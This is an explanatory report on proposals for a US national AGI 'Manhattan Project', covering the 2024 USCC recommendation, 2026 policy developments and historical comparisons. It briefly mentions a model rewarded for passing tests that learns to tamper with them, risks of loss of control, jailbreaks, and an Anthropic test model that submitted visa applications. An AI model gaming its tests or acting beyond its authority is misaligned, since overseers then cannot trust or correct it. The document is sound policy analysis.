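# Proposals for Government-Led National AGI Projects

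## What a national AGI project would be

A national AGI project is a programme that a government starts and directs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The government might do the work in its own laboratories or through private companies. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) begins its account of the idea in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Politicians and researchers have since used "AI Manhattan Project", "Apollo programme" and "megaproject" for plans that differ a good deal in who would fund the work, direct it and own the result. As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known project of this kind.

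### The basic terms

AGI is, roughly, AI that could do any desk job. It could keep a firm's accounts, translate a contract, plan a chemist's next experiment, and learn an unfamiliar job about as well as a capable new hire. Proposals set different thresholds for AGI, and the threshold determines when the project is finished. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the threshold at models that could automate all cognitive jobs at vast scale and speed. That is harder than matching human skill, because a model might draft contracts as well as a lawyer and still cost too much, or fail too unpredictably, to run a law office.

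Existing statutes are little help to anyone drafting a bill for a national AGI project. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. That includes a service that recommends films, so money appropriated for "artificial intelligence" in this sense could go to projects that have little to do with AGI.

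Superintelligence, in ordinary technical use, is AI far beyond the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The US government now uses the term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. The order does not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Federal pages about Super Intelligence may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence in the technical sense, such as one about a competition for schoolchildren.

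A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable models of its time. Training means running enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, until its outputs improve. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Berg and Ho estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second without stopping, they would need more than eighty million years to finish. Their figure for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025, is about twenty times higher. Developers buy compute as specialised chips housed in data centres. Many proposals start from these chips because a government can count them, pay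 for them or gather them in one place.

Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored in a file that may take a developer months and a fortune to produce, and anyone who copies it has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that argues for much tighter security, holds that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier developer. Its executive summary asserts this flatly and gives it as a main reason for the state to step in.

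Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Managers face a similar difficulty with people. Cleaners paid by the full bin bag may stuff the bags with clean paper, and a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. When a weak model does this, someone notices and corrects it. The more serious worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

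### Epoch AI's three features

Writing for Epoch AI, which researches trends in computing and AI, Berg and Ho conceded that nobody had clearly defined a "Manhattan Project for AI". They proposed three features that cover most of what people seem to mean by it. The US government would initiate the project, it would consolidate the private sector's AI resources, above all compute, and investment in compute would reach about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak.

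The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in the 2025 economy. NASA's budget at the height of Apollo was about 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion.

Of the three, spending least distinguishes a national project from what would happen anyway. Berg and Ho found that Nvidia's sales of AI hardware to US companies were on trend to reach roughly $244 billion a year, so companies could match Apollo's share of the economy without a government programme. Consolidation is the larger change. Several developers now each own some of the country's AI chips and use them for rival models. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling these chips would give the largest single project four to five times as much compute, even without extra power stations. Pooling would also end the competition between those developers.

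The definition was written to help estimate how large a training run such a project could manage. The analysis assumed ample money and political support, and deliberately left open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on companies. Those omissions matter a great deal to someone judging a bill. The definition's three features, origin, pooling and size, also do not determine a project's aim or who controls the result. A programme could have all three and aim at weather forecasting, or hand the finished weights to a private firm or a general.

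### How far the state can be involved

Governments already support AI in several ways, most of which fall well short of a national project. The table lists them from least to most state control.

| Form | What the government does | Who chooses what to train | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Pays for work that researchers propose | The researchers | The researchers or their university | A grant to a university group studying alignment |
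| Purchase contracts | Buys access to models, or orders adapted versions | The company | The company | Agreements to run commercial models on military networks |
| Partnership | Shares money, work, risk or control with companies | Both, under an agreement | Whoever the agreement names | The Genesis Mission, which aims at science, not AGI |
| One state-directed project | Sets the goal, pools resources and supervises the work | The government, often through contractors | Open to negotiation | The "AI Manhattan Project" of the proposals |
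| State ownership | Owns the laboratory, the chips and the models | The government | The government | None at the US frontier |

"Megaproject" usually refers to a single state-directed project, with or without state ownership. Writers sometimes extend it to a very large partnership, particularly one in which companies pool their chips. They seldom use it for grants or purchases, however large, because the government is then a funder or customer and each developer keeps its own plans. For example, a ministry that spent $50 billion on subscriptions to commercial models would not be running an AGI project.

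Direction and ownership are separate choices. The government could pay for everything and leave the weights with a contractor, or own a laboratory that a company manages for it. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats ownership and funding under separate headings, and other proposals would benefit from doing the same. A proposal for "a Manhattan Project" that doesn't fill in the table's middle columns leaves its most important terms to whoever negotiates the contracts.

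The vagueness also makes forecasts hard to score. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that around 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and that the national security state would then become heavily involved "in one form or another". *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* takes him to mean that the state would take over AI research and the major data centres. The essay finds his premises believable, including rapid growth in compute and the military importance of AGI, but denies that a takeover follows from them. Aschenbrenner was close to right if heavy involvement includes purchasing and security reviews, but nothing public as of December 2026 supports his prediction if it means what the table's last two rows describe.

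### The position in December 2026

Private companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models, and no state laboratory comes close. The US armed forces buy from the same industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. In its other dealings with developers, the government relies on early access to models, voluntary commitments and a coordinating task force.

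Early access comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists protecting national security systems and the Defense Department's own systems as tasks for the first thirty days. The important part for developers is a request that they give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models thirty days before release, down from ninety in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. Officials from the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers who take part can ask whether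 a model still in development is likely to qualify.

Sources disagree about how voluntary this is. The order's stated policy is to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's guide to the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concludes that federal leverage rests on incentives and partnership and notes that the order creates no new crimes. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* called the developers "voluntold". That description gained some support ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Lawfare examined the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (October 2026).

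The voluntary commitments are in the White House Accord, which Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, the day of the naming order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted six signatory firms. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the accord, each company should also use an outside auditor or evaluator to assess safety independently, and the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* quotes a passage in which the signatories allow that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord carries no legal penalty, but Trump has called it "morally binding".

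Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but the dates do not make the promise enforceable.

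Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), which relayed his post, it is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted a day after the announcement that he had not said what powers the task force would have.

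At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, says the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The Force's first case concerned a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders can put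 pressure on companies mostly through the offices they hold outside the Force. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies for deceptive practices whether or not the Force exists.

Neither the accord nor the Super Intelligence Force is a project to build AGI. The accord concerns how companies check models that they design, pay for and own. The Force's announced tasks are coordination, reporting and advice, and do not include pooling the developers' chips or training a model. The names could suggest otherwise, as could the government's website on the subject, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which opens with the statement that "America is in a race" for Super Intelligence. The site lists the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, and several programmes for schools and young people, but no programme to build AGI.

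The Force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to recommend how the government should handle AI. That deadline is about two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due.

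## What the proposals ask for

Most calls for a national AGI project are short. The best known, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, is a paragraph and two bullet points in a report of almost 800 pages. Anyone who has to turn such a proposal into a bill, or vote on it, can begin by looking for the goal, who should act, the funding, the legal powers, and the evidence that the country needs the project.

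A proposal for a national AGI project should say what the project is for, who would build it, what it would cost, whether the government has the legal authority to carry it out, and whether existing efforts already meet the need. If the proposal leaves one of these out, someone will still have to decide it, probably later and with less public scrutiny.

The goal and the evidence of need are harder to specify for AGI than for a bridge. Everyone can see when a bridge is finished, but experts could argue for years over whether a model counts as AGI, so the goal has to include a way to decide whether it has been met. The evidence has to show both that it matters who gets AGI first and that a government project would do better than the companies already trying. An argument for one of these claims is easy to mistake for an argument for both.

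### From Apollo to the Manhattan Project

People compared AI research to major government programmes well before anyone asked a government to run an AI project. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, used to describe the company as an Apollo programme for AI, meaning a long scientific effort with many researchers in one place. DeepMind's money came from investors and then from Google. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" to make advanced AI controllable.

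In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his account, rapid progress alarms the US government, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and the country builds a computing cluster that costs about a trillion dollars. He thought the government might work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with the AI laboratories and cloud providers. He did not expect it to seize the companies outright.

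Aschenbrenner mostly predicts a government project, but he also argues that one is the only acceptable way to build superintelligence. A reader can accept either claim without the other. His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so the lack of a project in December 2026 does not refute it. The forecast can do harm before then if officials treat it as settled and debate the project's design without asking whether to have one.

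A month after Aschenbrenner's essays, the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. These would have been several weapons programmes rather than one push for AGI. The draft also proposed a review of burdensome regulations and industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Trump did not issue it. His first AI order after he returned to office, in January 2025, called for an action plan and started no such projects.

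The Energy Department adopted the Manhattan Project comparison in 2025. That April it identified sixteen federal sites that might suit data centres, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". The department was offering land with power nearby, on which private firms could build. In November Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

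By 2026 the name "Manhattan Project" had become even less tied to AGI. *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) applies it to the Genesis Mission. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report whose foreword compares Chinese AI models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. The report's recommendations begin under the heading "Build the American Alternative", which refers to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The model would have to compete with Chinese ones, but it would not need to be AGI.

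The other change in 2026 was that prominent people in the industry began to call for slower AI development. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down that month, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in the same month that he later signed the White House Accord. A proposal to race to AGI with public money would now face opposition from people who run frontier AI developers, which was hardly the case in 2024.

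These texts differ in what they propose. The commission recommends a project. Aschenbrenner forecasts one and approves of it. Berg and Ho estimate how large one could get but don't say whether anyone should build it. Wright and Malmgren use the name for things that already exist or are under way. Some of these writers never asked for an AGI bill, so a sponsor who cites all of them in support of one overstates its backing.

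### What the commission is

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000. According to the USCC's website, its job is to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, report every year, and recommend laws or administrative action where appropriate. Mike Kuiken, a commissioner since before the AGI recommendation and now vice chair, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was about to approve normal trade relations with China and wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat.

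The commission, which Congress set up, only advises. It cannot appropriate money, write binding rules or give orders to the Pentagon. Some headlines in November 2024 wrongly presented its recommendation to Congress as Congress's own position, including The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

The commission's advice sometimes becomes law. The commission says Congress passed a 2018 act that adopted many of its 2017 recommendations on screening foreign investment. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the commission's stance on China as generally hardline and notes that it tends to call for relatively aggressive action. Because the commission's mandate is China, its AGI recommendation is likely to treat AGI mainly as a contest with China.

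### The recommendation of November 2024

The commission's annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, the first of which asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the full sentence and the definition that follows it.

The commission did not say whether the government should direct the development of AGI or buy access to it. The phrase "Manhattan Project-like" suggests that the state would direct the work itself. But armed forces acquire things by buying them, so on a plain reading the government could also fulfil the clause about "acquiring" AGI by purchasing access from whichever company built it.

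The definition has a similar problem. It describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then adds that they "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Usurp presumably means surpass, which sets a second, higher threshold. A model that does accounts, contracts and laboratory planning about as well as competent professionals meets the first threshold but not the second, which requires it to beat the best accountant, contract lawyer and chemist alive. Suppose Congress copied the sentence into a statute and promised contractors a final payment on completion. A company could claim the payment under the first threshold, and the government could refuse it under the second. The dispute would probably start early, when the two sides tried to agree on an acceptance test.

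MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, summarises two specific proposed measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI a "DX rating".

Congress grants much of the government's money a year at a time, but a company about to borrow several billion dollars for a data centre wants a customer who has promised to pay for longer than that. Multiyear contracting authority lets an agency make such a promise. It also constrains later Congresses, which may owe cancellation charges if the project disappoints or they change their minds. The commission named the kinds of companies that would receive the contracts, but not what they would have to do in return. It set no terms on who holds the model weights, whether officials may inspect a training run, or whether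 rival developers must share their chips.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the government place rated orders that suppliers must fill before ordinary commercial ones. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so a DX order also goes ahead of most other military orders. The Pentagon reserves it for a small number of programmes, including nuclear missiles. If a factory has sold its next two years of electrical transformers to a hospital chain, a power utility and an army base, and a DX order then arrives for an AGI data centre, the data centre gets its transformers first and the others wait. Because the rating doesn't increase supply, the choice of items it covers was important in 2024 and would still be important in any bill. A rating that covered chips, turbines and transformers would delay orders for many buyers who have nothing to do with AI.

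The largest gap in the commission's recommendation is money, since it asks Congress to "fund" the programme but gives no figure. "Manhattan Project-like" could mean about $122 billion, which is Berg and Ho's conversion of the Manhattan Project's peak year to today's economy, but a $500 million programme would also fit the wording. The recommendation also names nobody to run the project. Congress would establish it, the executive branch would sign contracts and the defence secretary would set priorities, which leaves it unclear who would be accountable.

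The commissioners did not mention AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of AI models in their list of recommendations. The list does include a request for an inquiry into the reliability of safety tests on consumer products and medical devices from China.

The commission's recommendation clearly has one of Berg and Ho's three features of an AI Manhattan Project, since the government would start it. The commission did not ask for private chips to be pooled, and a plan to contract with several leading companies could easily leave them competing. It also did not specify the project's size. Despite the name, the recommendation could lead to something close to existing defence contracting.

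### The case for it and the objections

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, made the case to Reuters. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". Kuiken made a similar argument at the commission's hearing, The Washington Times reported, saying the United States would find itself "at a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China's government reached AGI first.

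The journalist Garrison Lovely replied on the day the report came out. In its 793 pages he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending the programme, and nothing to support Helberg's statement that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely granted that the report describes China's wish to lead the world in AI. But he pointed out that the best-known source for this ambition, the State Council's 2017 plan, sets targets for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030 and for a body of AI law. These are industrial policy aims, which a government could meet without pursuing AGI. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

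Lovely also listed technical errors. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It also said that generative models "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code", which is not what they do. These errors suggest that nobody with a working knowledge of AI read the draft closely, which matters because the draft asks for a wartime level of effort. They do not settle whether the United States should build AGI.

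Readers who shared some of Lovely's worries still thought he had overreached. They argued that a public document from 2017 is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's views of AI. They also argued that the commission could be right about the enormous importance of AGI even if it muddled product names. Lovely answered that he had also relied on later material, and that the commission's failure to produce evidence was itself informative because its job is to find evidence about China.

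Lovely has the stronger argument, but only about what the commission had shown. The lack of public evidence is a strong reason to ask the commission for more before approving funding, even though it is weak proof that China had no AGI programme, since a state might hide one. The recommendation could still have been right. If AGI arrives within a few years and gives its first owner a lasting advantage, a government that waits for full proof of a rival's plans may act too late. But if the United States announces a race on thin evidence, China may then join it.

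Later testimony to Congress has tended to support Lovely's view. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to achieve AGI. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper by the commission's own staff, described a similar contest. Luong found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than their global competitors. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Luong described a loop in which wide use helps improve the models and better models attract more users. A country can win this contest without being first to AGI, and a secret American laboratory would do little to stop it from doing so.

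Helberg and Kuiken said little about why the United States would need a state programme to reach AGI first. Even if it is vital to beat China, American companies were already the leading developers in November 2024 and had a great deal of private money. The case for a state programme needs a reason to think it would go faster, or more safely, than those companies would alone. Pooling the developers' chips could be one, but the commission did not propose it. Kuiken's argument supports an American lead, but a lawmaker could accept all of it and still conclude that Congress should leave the companies alone.

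### What Congress did

Congress has not established the programme. The closest measure it has passed is a clause in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 that requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose subjects include AGI. The committee studies where AI is heading and how the department should respond, but it has no mandate to build anything.

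Proposals to regulate AI have also stalled. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Congress has so far declined to race for AGI or to regulate AI, leaving most AI policy to presidential orders and voluntary agreements with companies.

### What the commission asked for next

A year after the commission recommended an AGI project, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) listed 28 items, none of which publicly calls for one. The top item was a new agency for "economic statecraft", which would combine the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. The second is a single sentence that refers readers to a classified annex on advanced technology competition with China, so people without clearance cannot tell whether it concerns AGI. The 2025 report therefore does not prove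 that the commission abandoned the idea or that it continued to pursue it in secret.

The public items on AI dealt mostly with chips. The commission wanted Congress to require tracking technology in advanced chips that fall under export controls. It also wanted to move exports from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which customers in China could use certain powerful chips only over the internet, in data centres whose operators would check customers' identities and report suspicious activity. The operator could cut off a customer found to be working for the Chinese military, which a seller can't do once a chip has been shipped.

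Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) highlighted a different item, a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030. This is the closest public successor to the AGI programme, as it also combines a race, a national goal and a request for large sums. It is better drafted, because the commission named three fields in which quantum computers should show an advantage by that year: cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. But the evidence is weak. The commissioners wrote that for the purposes of the recommendation they presume China is "actively racing" toward quantum computers that can break codes, and is probably hiding its best work. They were at least open about the race being an assumption, whereas Helberg stated it as a fact in 2024.

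The commission can draft in detail when it wants to. In 2025, for example, it also asked for a government-owned, contractor-run factory for drones and other unmanned systems. The table compares the three requests.

| | AGI programme (2024) | Quantum First (2025) | Drone factory (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI, with two conflicting thresholds | An advantage in three named fields by 2030 | Systems ready for use within 12 to 24 months |
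| Who acts | The executive branch signs contracts; nobody is named to lead | Congress funds; a new institute develops the software | The Defense Department owns it; a contractor chosen by competition runs it |
| Money | No figure | "Significant funding", no figure | No figure |
| Legal powers | Multiyear contracts and a DX rating | No special powers | An instruction from Congress to the defence secretary |
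| Evidence of need | The danger of China being first | A presumption that China is racing | China's much larger industrial base |

The drone factory was easier to describe partly because it is far less ambitious than AGI. Still, the AGI recommendation left out who would own and operate the project and how the contractor would be selected, and a drafter could have specified those terms without knowing anything about how to build AGI. None of the three requests includes a cost estimate. Estimating costs is not really the commission's job, so a sponsor in Congress would need to get a figure elsewhere before the bill went any further.

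USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition" and another on its attempt to control every layer of AI, "from Wafer to Weights". It makes 30 recommendations, including ten key ones. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, covers the main proposals on AI, chips and data, none of which is an AGI project.

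The commission's concern about AI models has shifted to those Americans run on their own computers. It wants independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for designated purposes such as critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. A water company that had built its control software on a free Chinese model would have to get the model assessed and renew its permit periodically. The commission also wants more disclosure of where models come from, since a product with an American name may contain a Chinese model.

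Exporters of advanced AI processors to China would have to certify that the sale does not take manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs. The certificate would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the specialised packaging that joins them. Like the DX rating of 2024, it would put American needs first when parts are scarce. It is probably easier to get through Congress, because it would make Chinese buyers wait, whereas the DX rating would have made other American buyers wait.

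The third strand is data. In August 2026 Kuiken told Reuters that Congress should write a national data strategy and study how the government could treat data as an economic asset. "This is our most important recommendation," he said, as quoted in Chinese by 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The commission argued that American companies have largely used up the open internet as training material, while China systematically gathers data from factories, vehicles and businesses that web crawlers can't reach. The November report therefore proposes an American data initiative to coordinate how federal agencies manage their data, and a rule that people must actively consent before a broker sells their personal information. These two measures conflict somewhat, because the consent rule would make some data harder to collect.

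The commissioners have continued to speak about these subjects. In early December 2026, Kuiken and his colleague Leland Miller argued on air for tighter controls on chip exports. Two years earlier, Kuiken had called it imperative to race to the front of the line on AGI.

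## How far the Manhattan Project and Apollo comparisons hold

Calling an AGI programme a "Manhattan Project" implies that a government with enough money and talent can build AGI deliberately and to a schedule. That was true of the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but the proposals seldom explain why.

### How the Manhattan Project worked

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Britain, calculated that a few pounds of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could be enough. Their figure was too low, but their reasoning was sound. When the US Army took charge in the summer of 1942, the main questions left were how to produce enough bomb material and how to bring it together quickly enough to explode rather than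 fizzle.

Leslie Groves, an army engineer, commanded the Manhattan Project from September 1942. He bought land, signed contracts with firms such as DuPont, and had the top wartime priority for materials, much like today's DX rating. He chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to run the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb.

Nobody could tell in advance which way of making the material would work, so Groves paid for several at once. Engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 by three different methods, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium, an element that chemists had identified only in 1941. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that Hanford's plutonium would start reacting too early to work in their "gun" design, which fired one piece of material into another. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion,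 in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. The scientists did not trust implosion until they had tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, but they were confident enough in the uranium gun to use it on Hiroshima without a full test.

Groves kept the project secret mainly by dividing it up, so that people knew only what their own job required. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what the project was making, and neither did most members of Congress, which funded it. Harry Truman got a full briefing only after he became president. Los Alamos was the exception. Oppenheimer argued that scientists had to talk to one another to solve the bomb's problems, so the people who knew the most could share information most freely.

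Soviet intelligence had several sources at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, handed over a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he arrived, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on more. All three had jobs and clearances, and the Americans had relied on British vetting of Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet messages that pointed to him. Groves had kept the secret from the public and the enemy, but for years nobody in charge knew that it had reached the Soviet Union, the ally that became the next rival.

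### How Apollo worked

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The United States had only fifteen minutes of human spaceflight experience, and the Soviet Union was ahead. But engineers had long understood how rockets and satellites move, and large engines were already in development. They did not yet know, for example, whether two spacecraft could reliably meet in orbit or whether the Moon's surface would bear a lander's weight.

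NASA, a civilian agency, ran Apollo and paid companies to build most of the hardware. Its biggest early decision was how to reach the Moon. It could send a single enormous rocket straight there and back, use several smaller rockets to carry parts to Earth orbit for assembly, or use one rocket to send a mother ship and a light lander to lunar orbit. In the last plan, called lunar-orbit rendezvous, the lander would go down alone and later return to dock with the mother ship. Many engineers thought this was reckless, because a failed docking would strand the crew a quarter of a million miles from help. John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research centre, bypassed his superiors to argue that it would save a lot of weight, and NASA chose it in 1962.

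Groves built rival plants because he could not calculate which would succeed. NASA could work out on paper the weight and fuel that each route to the Moon required, so it compared the routes and committed to one. NASA also worked largely in public. Television networks broadcast the launches, and Congress held open hearings after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967.

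### Six conditions

The two programmes had several conditions in common that made them manageable. The table sets them against AGI as it stands in December 2026.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definable finish line | A nuclear explosion | A crew back from the Moon by the end of 1969 | Only if the bill specifies a test |
| Settled underlying science | Mostly, by 1942 | Yes | Partly |
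| A single buyer | The US Army | NASA | No |
| No private lead | Yes | Yes | No, companies are well ahead |
| Containable knowledge | For a few years | NASA hardly tried | Doubtful |
| One decisive use | A weapon | A public demonstration | Many uses, perhaps some decisive |

Congress could give the project a clearer endpoint by replacing the word "AGI" with a list of tasks and a pass mark, as air forces do when they order an aircraft with a given speed and range. Developers would then train their models for those tasks, so examiners would need to keep some of the tasks secret and change them often.

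The lack of a single buyer is harder to fix. The Army was the only customer for atomic bombs, so Groves could set the specification, inspect the work and cancel what he disliked. Frontier developers sell to banks, schools, programmers and the general public, and could survive the loss of their government contracts. The government would need legal powers to steer them, since its purchases give it limited influence.

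In 1942, no company was already partway to building an atomic bomb. A state AGI project today would have to buy, persuade or commandeer the leading developers, or start behind them. Much of the work would be taking over existing operations, which alone makes it a different kind of undertaking from the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

Knowledge about AI is also harder to contain than knowledge about bombs. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium before it could use Fuchs's information about the plutonium bomb. A spy who copies a model's weights does not have to repeat the training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, as they are scarce, physical and difficult to make, and they limit how many copies the spy can run.

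AGI could prove as decisive as the atomic bomb, but this is unproven. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, whereas AGI is generally expected to have many uses rather than a single purpose. Some of those uses, such as reading a rival's encrypted messages or disabling its networks, might still decide a conflict, and people who expect superintelligence soon after AGI would expect other decisive uses as well.

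### When money can buy progress

The most technical of the six conditions is that the science be settled enough. Levin and Maas (2020) examined it in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, before congressional commissions took up AGI. They asked how anyone could tell whether AGI was a "Manhattan Project" away, meaning that a huge, urgent engineering effort could achieve it within a few years.

Levin and Maas give the example of a bomb project in 1932. The US government could have spent 40% of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics that year and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet discovered fission, so nobody could have divided the problem into parts such as enrichment and metallurgy and assigned engineers to each. By 1942 this was possible, because the problem had a larger "surface area", Levin and Maas's term for the number of places where people and money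 can be put to use at the same time. Once the surface area is large enough, they say the field has reached a "runway", and a state can make rapid progress through a concentrated effort.

They saw three possibilities for AGI. The field might be approaching a runway but still need basic discoveries, which they thought most likely in 2020. It might already be on one, if making existing models larger would be enough. Or there might never be a runway, because a single cheap insight would complete AGI and a large budget would make little difference. Their main evidence for the first view was that hardly any leading laboratory said it had a full engineering plan for AGI, and none had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding.

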